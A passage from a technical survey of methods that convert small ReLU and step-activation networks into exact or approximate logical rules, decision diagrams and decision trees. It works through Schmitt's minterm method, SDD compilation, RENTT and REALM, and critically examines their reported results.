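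The method also applies to an ordinary network with one hidden layer, without retraining. A weighted sum of attributes equals the average of its values at the binary inputs, weighted by the minterm values. For the unit h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 0.5) of the example network, the pre-activation at x1 = 0.8 and x2 = 0.1 is 0.4. At the binary settings 00, 01, 10 and 11 of x1 and x2, it is −0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and the weighted average is −0.09 + 0.01 + 0.36 + 0.12 = 0.4. The new network can therefore use each unit's old pre-activation at a binary input as that unit's weight for the corresponding minterm, and it will compute the same output as the original for all attribute values between 0 and 1.

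### Strictly binary inputs

When every attribute is 0 or 1, one minterm has the value 1 and the rest are 0. A unit's pre-activation is then the weight on that minterm plus the unit's bias, and the unit is active if this sum is positive.

It helps to arrange the weights in a table with one row per unit and one column per binary input, adding each unit's bias to its weights. The signs in a column are the activation pattern of that input. Converting the example network gives three rows and 16 columns, four of which appear here as rows to save space:

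| Binary input | h1 | h2 | h3 | Pattern | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0000 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | 000 | −0.25 |
| 1001 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 101 | 1.25 |
| 1110 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 110 | 0.25 |
| 1111 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 111 | −0.75 |

A cell's share is the number of columns with the cell's signs, divided by 2^n. For example, four of the 16 columns have the signs of pattern 110, so that cell's share is 25%. Counting the inputs in a cell is hard for ordinary networks, but here it only requires checking each weight once. The count is easy because the network is so large, with as many inputs as the truth table has rows.

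The class of a binary input is just as easy to find, because the network's output is a single weight of the input's cell. An exact rule for a cell is the OR of the minterms whose binary inputs lie in the cell and whose weights exceed τ. This takes one bit per input and no rounding.

Most of the weights in a cell's map don't matter for binary inputs. Cell 110 of the example network has 16 minterm weights, but only four of the corresponding binary inputs lie in the cell. The other 12 weights matter only for fractional inputs such as (0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1), which lies in the cell and gives every minterm a positive value.

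Minterm inputs are also a poor choice for learning from strictly binary data. If the first layer is fully connected, a training example changes only the weights of its own minterm and the shared biases, so the network learns very little about combinations that don't occur in the data. With fractional attributes, each example usually changes all the weights.

### From weights to bits

For fractional inputs, the output is a weighted average of a cell's minterm weights. Logical expressions have minterm weights of 0 or 1, so Schmitt writes each real-valued weight as a binary number and turns each binary digit into an expression.

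In the paper's example, a cell has the weights −8, 3, 6 and 2, and τ is 2. A linear function f maps the smallest weight to 0 and the largest to just under 2^B, where B is the chosen number of bits. Dropping the fractional part leaves an integer that fits into B bits. With B = 2, the calculation is as follows:

| | ¬a ∧ ¬b | ¬a ∧ b | a ∧ ¬b | a ∧ b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | −8 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
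| Scaled weight | 0 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 2.85 |
| Integer | 0 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Bit level 1 (worth 2) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bit level 0 (worth 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last two rows are the truth tables of a ∨ b (bit level 1) and a xor b, which means "a or b but not both" (bit level 0). The cell's map is therefore approximately 2 × (a ∨ b) + (a xor b).

Scaling the weights and the threshold together changes no decisions. Dropping the fractions then lowers the scaled weights by about 1/2 on average, so Schmitt also lowers the scaled threshold by 1/2, from 2.86 to 2.36. The object with a = 0.8 and b = 0.1 had an output of 3.1 and now scores 2.38. A second object, with a = 0.5 and b = 0.6, had an output of 1.1 and now scores 2.1. Both stay on the correct side of the threshold, the first by only 0.02.

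Rounding can change a decision. If the weight of a ∧ b were 2.4, the network would assign the binary input 11 to class 1, because 2.4 exceeds 2. Truncation would reduce the scaled weight from 2.97 to 2, which is below 2.36, so the expressions would give class 0.

Schmitt shows that a weight reconstructed from its B bits is off by at most R/2^(B+1), where R is the difference between the largest and smallest weights. The average error is half that if the weights are evenly spread. The output has the same maximum error because the minterm values are nonnegative and add up to 1. (These figures ignore a tiny constant that keeps the largest weight below 2^B.) An object keeps its class if its output is further from τ than this bound. In the example, R is 14, so the bound with two bits is 1.75, which guarantees neither of the two decisions. Four bits reduce it to 0.44, which guarantees both.

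For binary inputs, comparing each input's weight with τ shows whether the rounding is harmless. With continuous attributes, some inputs normally have outputs too close to τ for the rounding to be harmless, however many bits are used.

The 2024 version scales only the weights of cells with one active unit. Scaling subtracts a constant from each unit's weights, so adding the scaled weights of two units subtracts the constant twice, and a cell with both units active needs a different threshold. The 2026 version avoids this problem by scaling the finished weights of all the selected cells together.

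### Bit levels and interactions

The expressions are meant to show how attributes interact, but the binary code can create an interaction that isn't in the map. In the map a + b, for example, each attribute contributes 1 regardless of the other's value. The minterm weights are 0, 1, 1 and 2, or 00, 01, 01 and 10 in binary, so the lower bit is a xor b and the upper bit is a ∧ b. Both expressions combine the attributes only because binary addition involves carrying.

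The attributes a and b really interact exactly when the weights of a ∧ b and ¬a ∧ ¬b have a different total from those of the other two minterms. In the example with weights −8, 3, 6 and 2, the totals are −6 and 9, so the attributes interact. Switching on b raises the output by 11 if a is off and lowers it by 4 if a is on.

### Grouping bits with Triadic Concept Analysis

A network with several cells has one bit for each combination of cell, minterm and bit level, so the bits form a three-dimensional table. Schmitt looks for boxes of 1s in this table because a single expression can describe many bits in a box.

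The boxes come from Formal Concept Analysis, a theory about tables that record which objects have which attributes. A concept in such a table is a set of objects and a set of attributes where every object has every attribute and neither set can be enlarged. When its rows and columns are placed side by side, a concept is a filled rectangle that can't be enlarged. Lehmann and Wille (1995) extended the theory to three dimensions by adding the conditions under which an object has an attribute. In Schmitt's version of this Triadic Concept Analysis, the three dimensions are cells, minterms and bit levels, and a concept is a box of 1s that can't be enlarged in any direction.

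The example with one cell has two concepts. The first covers the three minterms of a ∨ b at bit level 1, and the second covers the two minterms of a xor b at both bit levels. They overlap, and adding overlapping expressions would count some bits twice. Schmitt therefore picks concepts one at a time:

1. Find the concept with the greatest power, which is the number of cells times the number of minterms times the total worth of the bit levels.
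2. Add it to the list and set its bits to 0.
3. Compute the concepts of the remaining table and repeat until no 1s are left.

A table can have exponentially many concepts, so the algorithm considers only those that start from a single row or column of a slice. These are enough to cover every 1.

Both concepts in the example have a power of 6. Schmitt takes a xor b first, with weight 1 + 2 = 3, which leaves only a ∧ b at bit level 1, with weight 2. The map becomes 3 × (a xor b) + 2 × (a ∧ b). Taking the other concept first would give 2 × (a ∨ b) + (a xor b), as before. The two sums are equal for all values of a and b, but the first suggests an explanation about having both attributes and the second suggests one about having at least one.

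*TensOrMachine* (2018) addresses the more general problem of approximating a table of bits by a few boxes. Its boxes may overlap, because a bit is 1 if at least one box covers it. Schmitt can't allow overlaps because he adds the values of his expressions.

### Trees and comparisons

A list of minterms is hard to read, so Schmitt draws each expression as a tree. He trains an ordinary decision tree on all 2^n minterms, each labelled 1 if it belongs to the expression and 0 if not. For a ∨ b, the tree might test b first and, if b is off, test a.

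A fractional input follows every path of the tree at once, whereas an input to an ordinary decision tree follows only one. Each path's value is the product of its literals, and the tree's value is the sum over the paths that end in 1. The tree for a ∨ b has the value b + (1 − b)a, which is again 0.82 for a = 0.8 and b = 0.1. A path with d tests covers 2^(n−d) minterms, so short paths describe broad patterns.

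A domain expert can also check an extracted expression against a hypothesis by comparing their minterms. If the expression contains all the minterms of the hypothesis, the hypothesis implies the expression. The fraction of the 2^n minterms on which they agree measures how close they are.

Only some of the steps are exact:

| Step | Effect |
|---|---|
| Converting attributes to minterm values | exact |
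| Adding the weights of active units | exact |
| Scaling the weights and the threshold | exact |
| Truncating the weights to B bits | error of at most R/2^(B+1) |
| Dividing the bits among concepts and drawing trees | exact for the truncated weights |
| Dropping cells | inputs in those cells have no expression |
| Dropping concepts | no general guarantee |

Schmitt chooses which cells to keep by counting the training objects in each. He considers a cell essential if it contains many objects of both classes, and of little relevance if it is empty or contains only one class. Neither paper counts the binary inputs in each cell, so some cells needed for exact rules may be missing.

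### Shapley values of a cell

Schmitt also summarises each cell by the Shapley value of each attribute, a measure from game theory that divides a joint gain among players. Here, the attributes switch one at a time from 0 to 1. An attribute's Shapley value is the average change in the minterm weight when it switches, taken over all possible orders.

For the weights −8, 3, 6 and 2, switching *a* on changes the weight by 14 if *b* is off and by −1 if *b* is on, so the Shapley value of *a* is 6.5. For *b*, the changes are 11 and −4, which gives 3.5. The two Shapley values add up to 10, the difference between the weights for 11 and 00. Both are positive, even though switching on either attribute lowers the weight when the other is already on. Schmitt acknowledges that Shapley values don't show interactions.

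For a network trained on ordinary attributes, a cell's Shapley values are the coefficients of its affine map, so they can also mislead when changing an attribute moves the input into another cell.

### The banknote study

Schmitt tested the 2024 version on 1,220 banknotes, half of them authentic. The four attributes are the variance, skewness, curtosis and entropy of an image of the note. A network with 16 minterm inputs and three hidden units classified all 1,220 notes correctly. These were also its training data, so the result doesn't measure how well it would do on new notes. The notes occupied four of the eight possible cells:

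| Pattern | Authentic | Not authentic |
|---|---|---|
| 011 | 513 | 0 |
| 000 | 0 | 609 |
| 111 | 95 | 0 |
| 010 | 2 | 1 |

Three of the four cells each contain notes of only one class, so the activation pattern alone classifies all but the three notes in cell 010. The second unit is active for all 610 authentic notes and only one of the others, so its state alone gives the right class for 1,219 notes, or 99.9%.

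Schmitt noticed how well this unit separates the classes and interpreted cell 010, where it is the only active unit. The resulting expressions classify all the notes, although nearly all the notes lie in other cells. The highest bit level contains a single minterm, in which all four attributes are low, and gives 78% accuracy on its own. Using two levels gives 84%, and using three gives 98%.

The weights rounded to three levels therefore classify slightly less accurately than the unit they are meant to explain. In cell 010, the output is a multiple of that unit's pre-activation plus a constant, so the exact weights with a suitable threshold would classify 1,219 notes correctly. Rounding raises the errors from one to about 24. That may be acceptable for a readable summary, but an exact rule would need the unit's 16 unrounded weights.

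Schmitt also reduces the expressions to variance (v) and skewness (s) by adding the weights of minterms that differ only in the other two attributes. After scaling, the weights for ¬v ∧ ¬s, ¬v ∧ s, v ∧ ¬s and v ∧ s are 1, 0.44, 0.53 and 0. Rounding changes the two middle weights to 0.5 and gives

(¬v ∧ ¬s) + 0.5 × (v xor s),

which classifies 87% of the notes correctly. Schmitt takes the formula to describe how v and s interact. Written out, however, it equals 1 − (v + s)/2, so each attribute lowers the score by the same amount whatever the other one is. The xor comes from the binary code for 0.5. The unrounded weights are almost additive too, since 1 + 0 is close to 0.44 + 0.53. A better summary would be that a note is more likely to be authentic if the average of v and s is low.

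### The blood-donation study

The task in the 2026 study is harder. Schmitt trained a network with five hidden units to predict whether a person donates blood, using 178 people who did and 178 who didn't. The attributes are months since the last donation (recency), number of donations (frequency), total volume donated (monetary) and months since the first donation (time). The network's accuracy was 74%, using the threshold that maximised accuracy on the training data.

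The 356 people fall into 12 of the 32 possible cells. Assigning each cell its majority class would classify 225 people (63%) correctly, so the linear maps matter much more here than for the banknotes. Schmitt kept five cells, which contain 305 people, so the other 51 people get no expression.

With seven bits, the rounding error is at most 1/256 of the weights' range, and the full set of concepts was again 74% accurate. The paper doesn't report the concepts' fidelity to the network.

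Schmitt then looked for a few concepts that would be enough on their own. Power was a poor way to choose them, since the most powerful concept accounts for 19% of the total power but is only 55% accurate. Choosing concepts by their accuracy on the people in their cells worked better. Four concepts, each with a reported accuracy of at least 70%, cover all five cells, and Schmitt concludes that they are enough to approximate the network's accuracy.

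The majority class in each cell is a useful comparison:

| Cell | Donors | Others | Accuracy of majority class | Reported accuracy of concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00001 | 22 | 46 | 68% | 70% (shared) |
| 00101 | 29 | 34 | 54% | 71% |
| 10001 | 42 | 20 | 68% | 72% |
| 10100 | 23 | 10 | 70% | 72% |
| 11100 | 37 | 42 | 53% | 70% (shared) |

Only cell 00101 shows a large gain. The first and last cells share a concept with 10100, a single minterm (low recency, high frequency, high monetary and low time) with a reported accuracy of 70%, precision of 100% and recall of 9%. The three cells contain 82 donors and 98 others, so that precision and recall would give an accuracy of under 60%. All three figures fit cell 00001 alone, where finding two of the 22 donors with no false positives gives 48 correct answers out of 68. The reported 70% therefore probably applies only to that cell. In that case,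 none of the listed concepts has been shown to do much better than a majority guess in cell 11100, the largest of the five.

The Shapley values suggest that the same attribute can have opposite effects in different cells:

| Cell | Recency | Frequency | Monetary | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00001 | 0.044 | −0.026 | −0.026 | 0.008 |
| 00101 | −0.075 | 0.041 | 0.032 | 0.021 |
| 10001 | 0.062 | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.049 |
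| 10100 | −0.101 | 0.095 | 0.093 | 0.054 |
| 11100 | 0.081 | −0.119 | 0.011 | 0.005 |

Schmitt infers that recency and frequency depend strongly on the other attributes. Shapley values add up over active units just as the weights do, so one can trace the sign changes to individual units. Cell 11100 differs from 10100 only in that the second unit is also active. Subtracting the row for 10100 from the row for 11100 gives that unit's contributions, 0.182 for recency and −0.214 for frequency, which are enough to reverse both signs.

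The values for frequency and monetary need caution because the two attributes carry the same information. Every donation in this data set counts as 250 c.c., so the total volume is always 250 times the number of donations. If both attributes are scaled linearly to the range from 0 to 1, they are identical. Half of the 16 minterms make one high and the other low, a combination no donor can have. Yet one path in the tree for cell 10100 is "low recency, high frequency, low monetary". It has a positive value for real donors only because a frequency of 0.3, for example, counts as both 0.3 high and 0.7 low.

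### The limit on attributes

Both studies have four attributes, so their networks have 16 inputs. Ten attributes would need 1,024 inputs, and 20 would need more than a million. With 20 attributes, five hidden units would have over five million weights, far more than a small data set could determine. Converting an ordinary network avoids this training problem, but the expressions still range over 2^n minterms. Schmitt accepts that the number of attributes has to be small and leaves more complex networks to future work.

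For n binary attributes, Schmitt's method has the same limit as a full scan, which also handles 2^n cases and returns the exact class of each. The method is more useful for a few attributes that vary by degree, where no finite truth table describes the network.

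## Decision diagrams and decision trees as exact forms of a network

A decision diagram can sometimes exactly represent a classifier with hundreds of inputs, although a table with one entry per minterm would be far too large. A decision tree that tests hidden units is also exact, and its size depends on the number of cells.

### Compiling a network of switches

Shi and colleagues compile whole networks with step activations into Boolean circuits. Each unit computes a Boolean function, so it has an OBDD, which is equivalent to a small circuit of AND gates, OR gates and inverters. Connecting these circuits in the same way as the units gives a circuit for the whole network.

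This circuit is exact but hard to analyse because its parts share input variables. For example, if h1 and h2 in the example network only switched on and off, h1 would be on for 12 of the 16 inputs, h2 for eight, and both for seven. Multiplying the two shares would give six, which would be correct if the units had no variables in common, but both depend on x2.

The second step therefore compiles the circuit into a sentential decision diagram, or SDD. An OBDD node branches on one variable. An SDD node branches on several variables at once and, as *Proof Systems Based on Structured Circuits* (2026) explains, groups some of their settings together. The Boolean function of the example network shows how this works if the first branching is on x3 and x4:

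| x3 and x4 | Settings of x3 and x4 | Condition on x1 and x2 for class 1 | Settings of x1 and x2 that satisfy it |
|---|---|---|---|
| both 0 | 1 | x1 ∨ x2 | 3 |
| exactly one is 1 | 2 | x1 | 2 |
| both 1 | 1 | x1 ∧ ¬x2 | 1 |

The settings 01 and 10 share a branch because they leave the same condition on x1 and x2. Within a row, the two conditions have no variables in common, so their counts multiply. No input belongs to two rows, so the products add up to 1 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 8 class-1 inputs. In a larger SDD, the conditions are themselves SDDs, and counting takes time linear in the size of the diagram. *Compilation and Fast Model Counting beyond CNF* (2025) describes a broader class of circuits that still allow tractable counting, and any OBDD can be converted into such a circuit in linear time.

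OBDDs are a special case of SDDs, and an SDD can be exponentially smaller than any OBDD for the same function. To build an SDD, the compiler starts with a trivial SDD for each input and works through the circuit gate by gate, combining the SDDs that feed each gate. Combining two SDDs takes time proportional to the product of their sizes, but a long series of these steps can still take exponential time.

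### One diagram per cell for ReLU units

ReLU units don't fit this method directly, because they pass on numbers instead of bits.

Splitting the inputs by activation pattern solves this problem, since every condition inside a cell is a threshold function of the original inputs. For each cell, conjoining the OBDDs for the unit conditions with an OBDD for the condition that the affine map is positive gives a diagram of the cell's class-1 inputs. The disjunction of these diagrams represents the whole classifier.

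With the variables in the order x1 to x4, the diagrams for cells 100, 101, 110 and 111 have five, four, four and five nodes besides the leaves. The diagram for their disjunction has six. For any fixed order, a Boolean function has a single canonical OBDD, regardless of how it is built. The network with one hidden unit per term of the minimal DNF has nine occupied cells instead of six, yet it compiles to the same six-node diagram. Two networks therefore give the same class on every input exactly when their canonical diagrams, built with the same variable order, are identical.

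Another option is to round the weights and represent each ReLU output as a binary number, with one wire per digit. The resulting circuit is exact for the rounded network. Darwiche cites several studies that encode quantized networks in logic, although most aim to verify a network's properties rather than explain its decisions.

### The handwritten digits

Shi and colleagues tested their method on 16×16 black-and-white images of handwritten digits from the USPS dataset. They trained small convolutional networks to distinguish two digits. In each network, a 3×3 filter moves over the image in steps of two pixels to produce a 7×7 grid. A 2×2 filter reduces this to a 3×3 grid, which feeds a single output unit. They trained the networks with sigmoid units and then replaced these with step units, so the SDDs are exact for the step networks but not for the original sigmoid networks.

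The network that distinguished 0 from 1 was 98.74% accurate, and its SDD had 5,900 nodes and 28,735 edges. A list of all possible images would have 2^256 entries. The small filters probably made such a compact SDD possible, because with one filter per layer no unit has more than nine inputs. The same design has 58 hidden units, so a ReLU version could have up to 2^58 activation patterns, and compiling one diagram per cell could be infeasible. The study therefore provides little evidence about ReLU networks of this size.

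Shi and colleagues used the SDD to compute shortest explanations for individual decisions. Each explanation is a prime implicant satisfied by the image. For one image of a 0, the explanation was three white pixels. If those pixels are white, the network classifies the image as 0 whatever the other 253 pixels are, so it classifies at least an eighth of all possible images as 0. For an image of a 1, the explanation consisted of three patches of black pixels at the sides and two white pixels in the centre.

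Such strong guarantees also make the network easy to fool. Shi and colleagues kept the three white pixels and filled in the rest to look like a 1, and the network still classified the image as a 0. In the same way, they made it classify an image that looked like a 0 as a 1. They conclude that the network had learned which pixels best separate the two digits in the training set, not what makes a 0 or a 1. High test accuracy did not reveal this because the test images were all ordinary digits.

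### How many pixels must change

Shi and colleagues also measured robustness, the smallest number of input bits one must flip to change the class. One pass through an OBDD, from the leaves to the root, computes it for a single input. Leaves of the opposite class get the value 0, and leaves of the same class get infinity. Each internal node then gets the smaller of two values: the value of the child on the input's own edge, and one plus the value of the other child. The root's value is the robustness.

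To find the average robustness over all inputs, their algorithm first keeps only the class-1 inputs that remain in class 1 after any single flip. It then repeats the same test on the remaining set until the set is empty. The number of inputs that drop out in each round is the number at that level of robustness. The algorithm handles class 0 in a separate run.

In the example network, only 1100 remains after the first round for class 1, and only 0111 remains for class 0. Changing the class of either input takes two flips, while each of the other 14 inputs takes one, so the average is 1.125. For larger networks this calculation can take a lot of computation even with an SDD, because every round conjoins many diagrams.

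For 1 against 2, they trained two networks with the same design but different random starting weights:

| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 98.18% | 96.93% |
| SDD nodes | 1,298 | 203 |
| Average flips, all possible images | 11.77 | 3.62 |
| Most flips needed for any image | 27 | 13 |
| Average flips, test images | 4.47 | 2.61 |

The networks differ by only 1.25 percentage points in accuracy, but the first needs more than three times as many flips on average. That average mostly reflects meaningless images, because almost all of the 2^256 possible images look like random noise. On test images, the ratio falls to 1.7. The second network also misclassifies some test images when a single pixel changes.

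### Questions a diagram answers cheaply

Besides counts, a diagram gives marginals, the share of a class's inputs in which a given attribute is 1. It also shows whether an attribute is monotone, so that switching it on can change the class in only one direction. To test x1, one sets it to 0 in one copy of the diagram and to 1 in another, then checks whether any input is in class 1 in the first copy and class 0 in the second. If none is, switching x1 on never moves an input out of class 1.

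For the example network, the answers are:

| Attribute | Share of class-1 inputs where it is 1 | Possible class change when switched on |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 7/8 | 0 to 1 only |
| x2 | 1/2 | either direction |
| x3 | 3/8 | 1 to 0 only |
| x4 | 3/8 | 1 to 0 only |

The last column shows that x2 has opposite effects on different inputs. Marginals alone can be misleading, because the marginal of one half for x2 could suggest that the attribute has no influence.

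An attribute is irrelevant if it never affects the class. In a canonical OBDD, the irrelevant attributes are exactly those that no node tests. Without a diagram, deciding whether an attribute is irrelevant is NP-hard even for a single unit. In the digit network for 0 against 1, most pixels were monotone and many were irrelevant. The filters reach only the first 13 rows and columns, so at least 87 of the 256 pixels, those at the right and bottom edges, can't matter. There was also a less expected block of irrelevant pixels near the middle. These pixels affect only one second-layer output, and the SDD showed that the final output doesn't depend on that output.

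### A tree of hidden-unit tests

A decision tree can represent a ReLU network without turning its numbers into bits. Each inner node tests whether a hidden unit is active, and each leaf holds the affine map of one cell. For the example network with binary inputs, the tree is:

- If x1 + x2 ≤ 0.5:
  - if x2 + x3 + x4 ≤ 1.5, y = −0.25
  - otherwise, y = −2x2 − 2x3 − 2x4 + 2.75
- If x1 + x2 > 0.5 and x2 + x3 + x4 ≤ 1.5:
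  - if x1 + x4 ≤ 1.5, y = x1 + x2 − 0.75
  - otherwise, y = 3x1 + x2 + 2x4 − 3.75
- If x1 + x2 > 0.5 and x2 + x3 + x4 > 1.5:
  - if x1 + x4 ≤ 1.5, y = x1 − x2 − 2x3 − 2x4 + 2.25
  - otherwise, y = 3x1 − x2 − 2x3 − 0.75

The tree has five tests and six leaves. The first branch doesn't test h3 because h3 can't be active there. *Towards Rigorous Understanding of Neural Networks via Semantics-preserving Transformations* (Schlüter, Nolte and colleagues, 2023) automatically removes such tests when earlier tests on the path already imply the answer. It also merges equivalent subtrees, which turns the tree into a graph. If the inputs could take any real value, all eight patterns would occur and the example tree would need seven tests.

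The size of a full exact tree can grow exponentially with the number of units in the network. Nolte, Schlüter and colleagues (2023), in *The Power of Typed Affine Decision Structures*, consider such a tree infeasible even for medium-sized networks, so they restrict the tree to the region of interest, such as the images close to a given one.

Unlike an OBDD, this kind of tree has no canonical form. Its tests are inequalities that depend on each other, and the tests for later layers change with the activation pattern of the earlier layers. Schlüter and colleagues estimate that forcing the tests into a fixed order would typically make the representation's size doubly exponential in the number of units. To compare two networks, they instead subtract one tree from the other, which takes time proportional to the product of their sizes. The result is 0 everywhere exactly when the networks have the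 same output, and otherwise it shows where they differ and by how much.

Equal outputs are a stricter requirement than equal classes. On the input 1110, the example network outputs 0.25 and the network with one unit per term outputs 0.5. Their OBDDs are identical, but subtracting their trees would reveal this difference.

### RENTT

Monke and colleagues call their conversion RENTT, for Runtime Efficient Network to Tree Transformation. It builds the tree from a network and a data set:

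1. Fold each bias into the weights by adding a constant input of 1, and create the root.
2. For each layer, compute the activation pattern of every record up to that layer and collect the distinct patterns.
3. For each pattern, multiply the weight matrices with the inactive units set to 0. This gives the next layer's tests in terms of the original inputs.
4. Add nodes for these patterns, and repeat until the last hidden layer. The leaves hold the affine maps.

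Adding a branch later for a pattern that no record has requires the original weights, so one must also keep the network. Monke and colleagues mention that removing only impossible patterns would make the tree exact for unseen inputs, but would take much more time and memory. When the inputs are binary and a full scan is feasible, one can simply use all admissible inputs as the data set instead.

The Car Evaluation data set contains all 1,728 possible cars, and Monke and colleagues describe their pruned trees as exact for the training and test data together. If so, their tree for this data set is exact for every valid input. The network has 12 hidden units in two layers, and its tree has 398 nodes, compared with 8,191 for a complete tree with 12 levels of tests.

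The other trees for networks of this size had between 39 and 201 nodes. One of these networks had learned the linear function 4a + b + 0.001c almost perfectly, but its tree still had 48 nodes, because the tree reflects how the network divides its inputs even when a single formula would be nearly enough. Some tests in this tree must have only one branch, since a tree in which every test has two branches has an odd number of nodes.

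For a larger network with 96 hidden units, trained to predict forest types from 581,012 records, the tree had 7,638,684 nodes, or about 13 per record.

Monke and colleagues compared RENTT with ECDT, an earlier exact conversion by Nguyen and colleagues. They fitted curves of the form a·x^b to the run time and memory, where x is the number of hidden units:

| | RENTT | ECDT |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent b for run time | 1.3 to 1.5 | 18.9 to 19.0 |
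| Exponent b for memory | 1.7 to 1.9 | 8.6 to 8.7 |
| Projected run time for 10,000 units | 3 to 30 minutes | about 6 × 10^49 years |
| Projected memory for 10,000 units | 31 to 630 GB | at least 2 × 10^23 GB |

The projections for ECDT are only illustrative, because exponential growth eventually outpaces any such curve. RENTT's advantage probably comes mostly from its pruning. Its tree has at most one path per record, so the number of nodes grows at most in proportion to the number of units. The experiments therefore show that converting the part of a network that a data set uses takes little computation, but not that a complete conversion does.

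### Feature effects from the leaves

Monke and colleagues concede that a tree with a weighted sum in every test is too complex to read directly, so they summarise its leaves. An attribute's effect in a cell is its coefficient in the cell's affine map. Its contribution to a decision is that coefficient times the attribute's value.

Contributions are a poor summary for binary inputs, because an attribute that is 0 always contributes 0. For the input 1110 in the example network, the contributions are 1, −1, −2 and 0, plus a constant of 2.25. Although x4 contributes 0, switching it on would change the class. The prime implicant x1 ∧ ¬x4 correctly includes the condition that x4 is off.

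For the whole network, they average each effect over the cells, giving every cell equal weight. In the example network, cell 101 contains one input and cell 110 contains four, so weighting by inputs gives different results:

| Average effect | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each cell counts equally | 1.33 | −0.33 | −1 | −0.33 |
| Each input counts equally | 1.25 | −0.25 | −1 | −0.5 |

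The second row equals the average change in y when the attribute switches from 0 to 1. This holds because the example has half-integer biases and hidden weights of 0 or 1, and isn't true in general. The first row makes x2 and x4 look equally important, although x4 lowers the output twice as much on average.

Monke and colleagues treat their RENTT values as ground truth and report that LIME and SHAP, two popular methods that estimate importance by querying a model, differ from them by more than 150% on every data set. Part of the gap arises because SHAP measures contributions relative to an average prediction, while RENTT starts from the constant in the cell's map. When they corrected for this difference, the SHAP and RENTT values agreed for the absolute-value function. The comparison therefore doesn't prove that LIME and SHAP are wrong by that amount.

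### Tree, diagram or DNF

The three forms can differ greatly in size, and none is always the smallest:

| Classifier | Tree of unit tests | OBDD | Smallest DNF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example network | 5 tests, 6 leaves | 6 nodes | 4 terms |
| Network with one unit per term | 8 tests, 9 leaves | 6 nodes | 4 terms |
| At least 5 of 10 inputs, one hidden unit | 1 test, 2 leaves | 30 nodes | 252 terms |

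The tree depends on the particular network, while the other two depend only on the classes it assigns. An OBDD also depends on the order of its variables. For (x1 ∧ x2) ∨ (x3 ∧ x4) ∨ … ∨ (x19 ∧ x20), a DNF with ten terms, an OBDD needs 20 nodes if it tests the inputs in numerical order and 2,046 if it tests all the odd-numbered inputs first.

To turn a diagram into a DNF, Darwiche writes one term for each path that leads to the class. The six-node diagram of the example network gives 10--, 110-, 1110 and 0100, the same four rules that merging the NN2Rules list gives. They are longer than the minimal DNF because every path must follow the variable order. They don't overlap, so the numbers of inputs they cover add up to eight. In larger diagrams, many paths can share the same nodes, so the DNF can be exponentially longer than the diagram.

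The forms also make different questions easy:

| Question | Tree of unit tests | OBDD | DNF of prime implicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| What class does an input have? | easy | easy | easy |
| What was the output y? | easy | not stored | not stored |
| How many inputs are in class 1? | hard | easy | hard |
| Is an attribute irrelevant? | hard | easy | easy |
| Does another network give the same classes? | hard | easy, with the same variable order | hard |

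"Hard" here means no known method is fast in every case. Counting is hard for a tree because even a single test can be an arbitrary threshold function, and for a DNF because its terms overlap.

A large diagram is no easier to read than a large tree, but a person can read one term of a DNF without reading the others. Shi and colleagues used a program to search a diagram's 5,900 nodes and showed the reader a single term, which consisted of three white pixels.

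## Shortening the rules and checking them

A list of several thousand terms is hard to use, even if each term is easy to read. DNF minimisation shortens a formula without changing its outputs, while pruning by training support changes some of them. Merging cells, dropping rules, or training a network whose rules are short from the start can also give a shorter description. Some of these methods also change the classes that the rules assign, so anyone who shortens the rules needs a way to prove that they still match the network.

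### Merging cells exactly

Pure cells of the same class can merge without changing any class, and the merged rule often needs fewer conditions. In the example network, merging replaces four rules of three conditions each with two shorter rules. Cells 100 and 101 contain only class-1 inputs and differ only in h3, so the rule "if h1 is active and h2 is inactive, the class is 1" covers both. Cells 000 and 010 contain only class-0 inputs and are the only cells in the cube where h1 is inactive, so their rule needs one condition, x1 + x2 ≤ 0.5.

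Merging pure cells preserves the class but not the output y. To preserve y, the merged cells must share an affine map. *SkelEx and BoundEx* (2023) presents an algorithm that extracts linear regions and merges those with the same gradient. This is safe for neighbouring regions because the network's output is continuous, so the two maps must agree on the shared wall. Regions that don't touch can have the same gradient but different constants. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) has slope 0 both below 0 and above 1, but equals 0 in the first range and 1 in the second.

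Mixed cells can also merge if a single threshold function classifies all their inputs correctly. The example network then needs only two groups:

- If at most one of x2, x3 and x4 is on, the class is 1 exactly when x1 + x2 > 0.5.
- If at least two of them are on, the class is 1 exactly when 3x1 > x2 + x3 + x4.

These two rules agree with the network on all 16 inputs. One group would not be enough, because switching on x2 moves some inputs into class 1 and others out of it, and no single threshold function can do that.

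Exactness depends on how one chooses the linear function for each group. Suppose one fits y by least squares over the eight inputs in each group, instead of looking for a function that separates the classes. In the group where h2 is active, the fitted function classifies every input correctly. In the other group, the fit is 0.875x1 + 0.75x2 + 0.5x4 − 0.4375. For the input 0001 it gives 0.0625, which means class 1, but the network outputs −0.25, which means class 0. Fidelity therefore falls to 15/16, although the groups are unchanged.

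### REALM

*REALM*, from September 2026, merges cells on a much larger scale and fits approximate linear models to the groups, which it calls regimes. It trains a student network with a single wide hidden layer to imitate a trained deep network, the teacher, and then clusters the student's activation patterns. A pattern's distance from a cluster's centre is an average of squared differences, with extra weight on units that are active in the pattern. Every input in a cell has the same pattern, so each regime is a union of whole cells.

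Each regime has its own linear model. A prediction is a weighted average of these models' outputs, usually with most of the weight on one regime. To explain why an input belongs to a regime, a separate linear classifier, called the gate, learns to predict the regime from the input.

The experiments used three tabular data sets and three image data sets. The image data sets were MNIST (10 regimes), Flowers (10) and CIFAR-10 (20), where the linear models use learned image features instead of pixels. The tabular results below use root-mean-square error (RMSE), where lower is better, and AUC. AUC measures how well a model ranks examples of a class above the others, and 1 is perfect.

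| Data set | Regimes | Measure | Teacher | Student | REALM | AUC of the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike Sharing | 50 | RMSE | 89.5 | 90.4 | 142.3 | 0.988 |
| California Housing | 150 | RMSE | 0.515 | 0.525 | 0.608 | 0.738 |
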